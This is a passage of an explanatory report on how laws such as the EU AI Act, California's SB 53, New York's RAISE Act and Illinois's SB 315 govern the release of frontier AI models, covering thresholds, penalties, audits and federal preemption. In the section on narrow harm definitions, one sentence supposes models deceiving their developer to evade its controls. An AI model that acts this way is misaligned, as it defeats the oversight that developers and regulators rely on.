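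The bill would not have required developers to get official approval for a release. They would have judged the risk themselves, and a court might have reviewed that judgement later. Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. After legislators amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict version of the vetoed bill. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he seems to have accepted a size threshold once the duties were lighter.

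### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models, its name for foundation models, began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary partly addresses Biderman's complaint that developers keep their data secret.

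A provider has more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. It must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including with adversarial tests. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore know about a model before its release, but the provider does not need approval to release it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is similarly capable.

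Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which include the most powerful open-weight models. It also requires a genuinely open licence. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a licence like Llama 2's, which required the largest companies to ask for separate permission, does not qualify.

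### How the Code of Practice fits in

The Act describes these duties in general terms. In July 2025, independent experts working for the Commission completed a Code of Practice that explains how to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other providers must show it in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In 2022, by contrast, a developer that ignored the joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had no underlying legal duty to fulfil.

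Signatories of the safety chapter set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to release a model only if it meets them. In most cases they must let independent evaluators test the model, and they send the Commission's AI Office a report on it. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but a regulator can now question a company's conclusion.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

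A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the same article, if a provider offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. None of the groups that proposed release norms in 2021 and 2022 had any such power.

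### Three state laws

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
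|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who checks | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | Emergency management agency, attorney general, independent auditor |
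| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Serious incidents without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

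Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists ten matters the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company will then apply, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards.

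Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, gives the maximum as $1 million. If a company's framework forbids releasing models above a certain level of risk, the state can therefore punish the company for releasing one. But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could remove a promise to pause from its framework, as Anthropic did from its own policy in February 2026, and still comply with SB 53 by explaining why.

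Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new model. Google's critics had no such deadline to cite in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company can still publish the assessment and the weights at the same time, which leaves nobody time to object. The law's definition of deployment covers open-weight release because it includes letting others copy or modify a model, but the law requires no additional test for open weights.

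SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Unlike the FTC's power over deception, this rule does not depend on whether a claim matters to consumers, so it is much better suited to promises about safety.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul made her signature conditional on changes, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026),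 and in March 2026 she signed an amended version much closer to California's law. It dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

### An auditor chosen by the company

Illinois added a yearly independent audit in a law the governor signed in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within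 30 days of receiving it.

That is more than the White House Accord requires, since the Accord's auditors report to the company's board. However, the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A company with a lax framework could pass the audit and publish a dangerous model.

Illinois and New York also bar large developers from deploying a model until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the regulator does not consider the model's risks, so the requirement only resembles a licence to release. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

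### Which laws can stop a release

| Measure | Disclosure | Risk management | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the federal government | None | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Published safety protocol and audit reports | Testing, safeguards and the ability to shut a model down | Ban if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act as first passed (replaced) | Published safety protocol | Testing and safeguards | Ban if the risk is unreasonable |
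| EU AI Act | Documentation, data summary and incident reports | Testing and reduction of systemic risk | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| SB 53 | Published framework, risk assessments and incident reports | Whatever the company's framework promises | Only limits that the company sets itself |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus registration |
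| SB 315 | As in California, plus audit reports | As in California | As in California, plus registration |

None of these measures would require a developer to get official approval of a model's safety before releasing it. Only the EU's law currently lets a regulator remove a model from the market. The state laws mainly require reports, although they also penalise a company for breaking its own framework.

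The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier example of two equal developers, a penalty deterred release only if it was greater than the advantage from releasing. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If an early launch were worth $10 million to it, a $1 million fine would not be enough to make it wait. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue and grows with the company. The state penalties may still get companies to do the paperwork, because publishing a report costs little and being caught without one is embarrassing.

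### What legislators took from voluntary practice

California's legislature found that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use almost the same words. This is direct evidence that legislators had learned from a voluntary scheme, but that scheme was the publication of safety frameworks, which companies began in 2023. California's findings do not mention the proposals of 2021 and 2022.

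Some of the people who worked on the voluntary norms also contributed to the later laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 cites their report as a source of its principles. Rishi Bommasani, who had helped propose Stanford's review board in 2022, was one of the report's lead writers. He was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency chapter of the EU's code. He may have brought lessons from the earlier work, though neither law creates a board like the one he helped propose.

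The later laws correct several weaknesses of the voluntary norms. They name the companies that must act, give an outside authority power to enforce the duties, and set penalties for violations. They also apply to every developer that meets the thresholds, so a careful company no longer has to rely on its rivals to volunteer, or make an agreement with them that might violate antitrust law.

Industry pressure weakened some of these corrections. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's supporters addressed opponents' concerns by removing independent audits due to start in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will send the legislature recommended changes each year.

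### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried to replace the state laws but have not yet passed a statute to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some broadband funds.

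An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still affect state legislation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with thresholds like California's. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

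In June a draft in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. All three state laws require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits.

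Trahan changed course after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November she published an outline for a federal law that would set only minimum rules and let states keep stronger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. It also mentions a proposal from a business group, the Leadership Now Project, to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. None of the state laws gives officials that power over release.

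The industry argues for a single national law because companies cannot easily follow dozens of different ones. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued in December that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is weaker against these three laws than against state AI laws in general, because their thresholds are identical and their main duties fall on companies with large revenues. Illinois will also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but only if they require independent audits.

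### Developers below the thresholds

The thresholds exempt universities and volunteer groups such as EleutherAI, which could not afford a compliance department. They also leave some risks unaddressed. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and require another law.

In all three states, a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic report and disclose critical safety incidents. But the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A well-funded startup that wants attention for its first powerful model is in much the same position as the challenger in the earlier example, which needed the largest penalty to make it hold back.

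Developers can also train capable models with less computing. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open-weight model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the state threshold and one-third of the EU's. DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading closed models of the time. The Commission could designate such a model as posing a systemic risk, but the states have no equivalent power.

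The state laws also define harm narrowly. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Spam, propaganda and sexual images of real people, which worried the people who proposed the earlier norms, would rarely qualify. Even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have been reportable in California. Since nobody was hurt, it would have counted only if it had caused harm on that scale, or if the models had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

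### Foreign developers and published weights

The European Commission explains that the EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. New York's law similarly covers models that anyone deploys in the state. But a foreign company with no staff or property in either place can ignore a fine more easily than Google can. The Commission could still threaten the company's access to European customers, but that access matters less to a developer that gives its weights away.

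The RAISE Act does not treat companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A platform that offers a foreign model for download therefore has none of the developer's duties under that law, even though it might be easier to pursue than the developer. This spares hosts from assessing every file that users upload, but it may leave nobody responsible for the model whom New York's attorney general can easily pursue.

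Even the EU's strongest power has limited effect once a model's weights are public. The Commission could require a provider to withdraw the model, and the provider could take down its official copy, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded, just as Hugging Face could not recall GPT-4chan.
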